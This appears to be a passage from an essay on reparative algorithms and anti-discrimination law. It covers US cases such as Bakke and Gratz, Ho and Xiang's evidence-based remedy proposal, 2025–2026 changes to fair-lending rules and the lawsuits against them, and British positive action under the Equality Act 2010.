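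Suppose a bank requires a 20% deposit from everyone. If this excludes far more of Group 2 than Group 1 without a good business reason, it could be disparate impact. If the bank responds by asking Group 2 for only 10%, that is disparate treatment of Group 1. New Haven faced this problem when it discarded the results of a firefighter promotion test because no Black candidate would have been promoted. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that discarding the results because of race was discrimination.

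A deeper disagreement concerns what discrimination law is for. The anti-classification view is that institutions should stop sorting people by race. The anti-subordination view is that the law should break down hierarchies between groups, even if this means taking race into account. Reparative algorithms depend on the anti-subordination view, but the Supreme Court has moved steadily towards anti-classification.

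The US Supreme Court has been especially wary of remedies for discrimination by society in general. In *Bakke* (1978), the medical school of the University of California at Davis defended reserving places for minority applicants partly as a remedy for past discrimination. The school was young and could not identify any discrimination of its own. Justice Lewis Powell rejected "societal discrimination" as a ground, calling it an "amorphous concept of injury that may be ageless in its reach". Without a particular wrong, a court cannot tell how large a remedy should be or when it should end. Davis and colleagues would answer that this kind of harm is real because no single person or institution caused it, but their proposal does not say how large the remedy should be.

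### An argument from government contracts

In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) looked for a legal way to use algorithms to repair past discrimination. They warn that most fairness methods resemble the University of Michigan admissions system that the Supreme Court struck down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). That system gave minority applicants 20 extra points out of 150. A lender that sets a separate cut-off for each race does much the same thing.

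Courts had been more flexible about government contracts. Some programs let a minority-owned firm win with a higher bid than its competitors, provided the government had a "strong basis in evidence" that it had contributed to the discrimination behind the gap in contracts. Governments usually rely on a disparity study for this evidence. If minority-owned firms are 20% of a city's qualified builders but get 12% of its contracts, for example, the study has to rule out other explanations for the eight-point gap, such as differences in experience.

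Ho and Xiang want to apply the same standard to algorithms. An institution would measure its own past discrimination and correct for that amount. If Michigan had found that its preference for the children of former students put minority applicants at a 20-point disadvantage on average, the 20-point bonus would have had a basis. Darlington's k would then be based on evidence as well as values.

Knowing the cause of a disparity can also change how to correct it. Suppose a company's hiring model rewards applicants for taking optional computer science courses, and minority students avoided those courses because they felt unwelcome. It would be better to give the courses less weight for minority applicants, because the number they took is a poor indicator of how well they would do the job. Lowering the cut-off for those applicants would ignore the reason for the gap.

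This is one of the few proposals in which historical research sets a number in the formula. It also limits which institutions can act. An old bank could search its files for the districts it refused, but an online lender founded ten years ago would find nothing, even though its applicants' savings reflect the same history. The Federal Housing Administration has a long record, so the dispute among economic historians over which agency did the damage could matter in court. Ho and Xiang write mainly about public bodies, and they concede that many injustices would go without a remedy because nobody could trace them to the institution using the algorithm. A federal court has already struck down a remedial Defense Department program because its disparity studies were not robust enough.

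In June 2023 the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It found the universities' goals, such as diversity, too vague for judges to measure, but it kept the exception for remedying specific, identified discrimination that was illegal. Ho and Xiang's route therefore remained legally available, though it has become narrower in practice. Within a month of the ruling, a federal judge in Tennessee stopped the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain minorities were disadvantaged when it chose firms for a contracting program.

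### The law in late 2026

In April 2025 President Trump issued an order, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", that told federal agencies to abandon disparate impact as far as the law allowed. Davis and colleagues doubt that a meritocracy ever existed. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

The change that matters most to lenders came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the new rule, which the Bureau published on April 22 and which took effect on July 21. The Bureau now holds that the Act does not cover disparate impact. It also restricted special purpose credit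 programs, which let lenders offer credit to disadvantaged groups on special terms. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programs.

These programs were the closest thing to a lawful reparative lending rule. In *Race-neutral vs race-conscious*, So and D'Ignazio used a predictive model to estimate that offering race-conscious versions nationwide would be two to three times as effective as existing programs at closing the racial gap in housing wealth.

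The Bureau argued that fifty years of laws against credit discrimination had "substantially reshaped credit markets". Its opponents point to a 30-percentage-point gap in home ownership between Black and white Americans in 2022, wider than in 1960, as Rouzer (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Both claims could be true, because lenders may treat applicants much better than they did in 1976 while families still lack the wealth that earlier refusals cost them. The case for reparative lending rests mainly on this missing wealth, whereas the Bureau's argument concerns lenders' conduct.

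Using a substitute for race might not get round the rule. Lenders may still target programs by place or income, but a neutral criterion counts as discrimination if someone designed it to stand in for race in order to help or harm a group. If a designer chose certain postcodes to repair the effects of redlining and said so, that statement could be used as evidence against the program.

In August 2026, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged special purpose credit programs (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). Some banks had already closed their programs, according to *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place, 2026).

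The Bureau's position is not final. On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued to overturn its rule, the second such case according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Courts do not have to accept the Bureau's reading of the Act, and borrowers can still bring their own claims. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act. New York and Illinois have their own lending laws, and New York's regulator reminded lenders on the day the rule appeared that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Greenberg Traurig advises lenders that work in several states to keep checking for disparate impact.

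The new limits on special credit programs apply to for-profit lenders, so they do not stop a city from paying housing grants. But a city that chooses recipients by race must still satisfy the Constitution, and opponents of Evanston's program sued on that ground in 2024.

### Positive action in Britain

British law allows an institution to act to reduce a disadvantage it did not cause. Under section 158 of the Equality Act 2010, an organisation may take "positive action" if it reasonably thinks that people who share a protected characteristic suffer a disadvantage connected to that characteristic. The action must be a proportionate way of reducing the disadvantage. The general social discrimination that Justice Powell would not consider can therefore be enough to justify positive action.

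In 2020 the UK Supreme Court applied this section to a housing charity in Hackney, London, that let its homes to Orthodox Jewish families. The court ruled against a mother from outside the community who had been waiting for a suitable home. The judges accepted that the Orthodox Jewish families faced poverty, prejudice and a shortage of large homes, and that reserving the charity's homes for them was proportionate. British courts also have to decide how much a remedy may harm other people, but they do it by weighing that harm against the disadvantage, without first identifying who caused the disadvantage.

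Even so, bonus points like those that Davis and colleagues propose for Amazon would probably be unlawful in Britain. An employer there may favour a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group only if the competing candidate is equally well qualified. Cheshire Police tried to meet this condition by treating all 127 applicants who had passed its interview as equal, and then favouring those from under-represented groups. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled in favour of a white heterosexual man the force had rejected.
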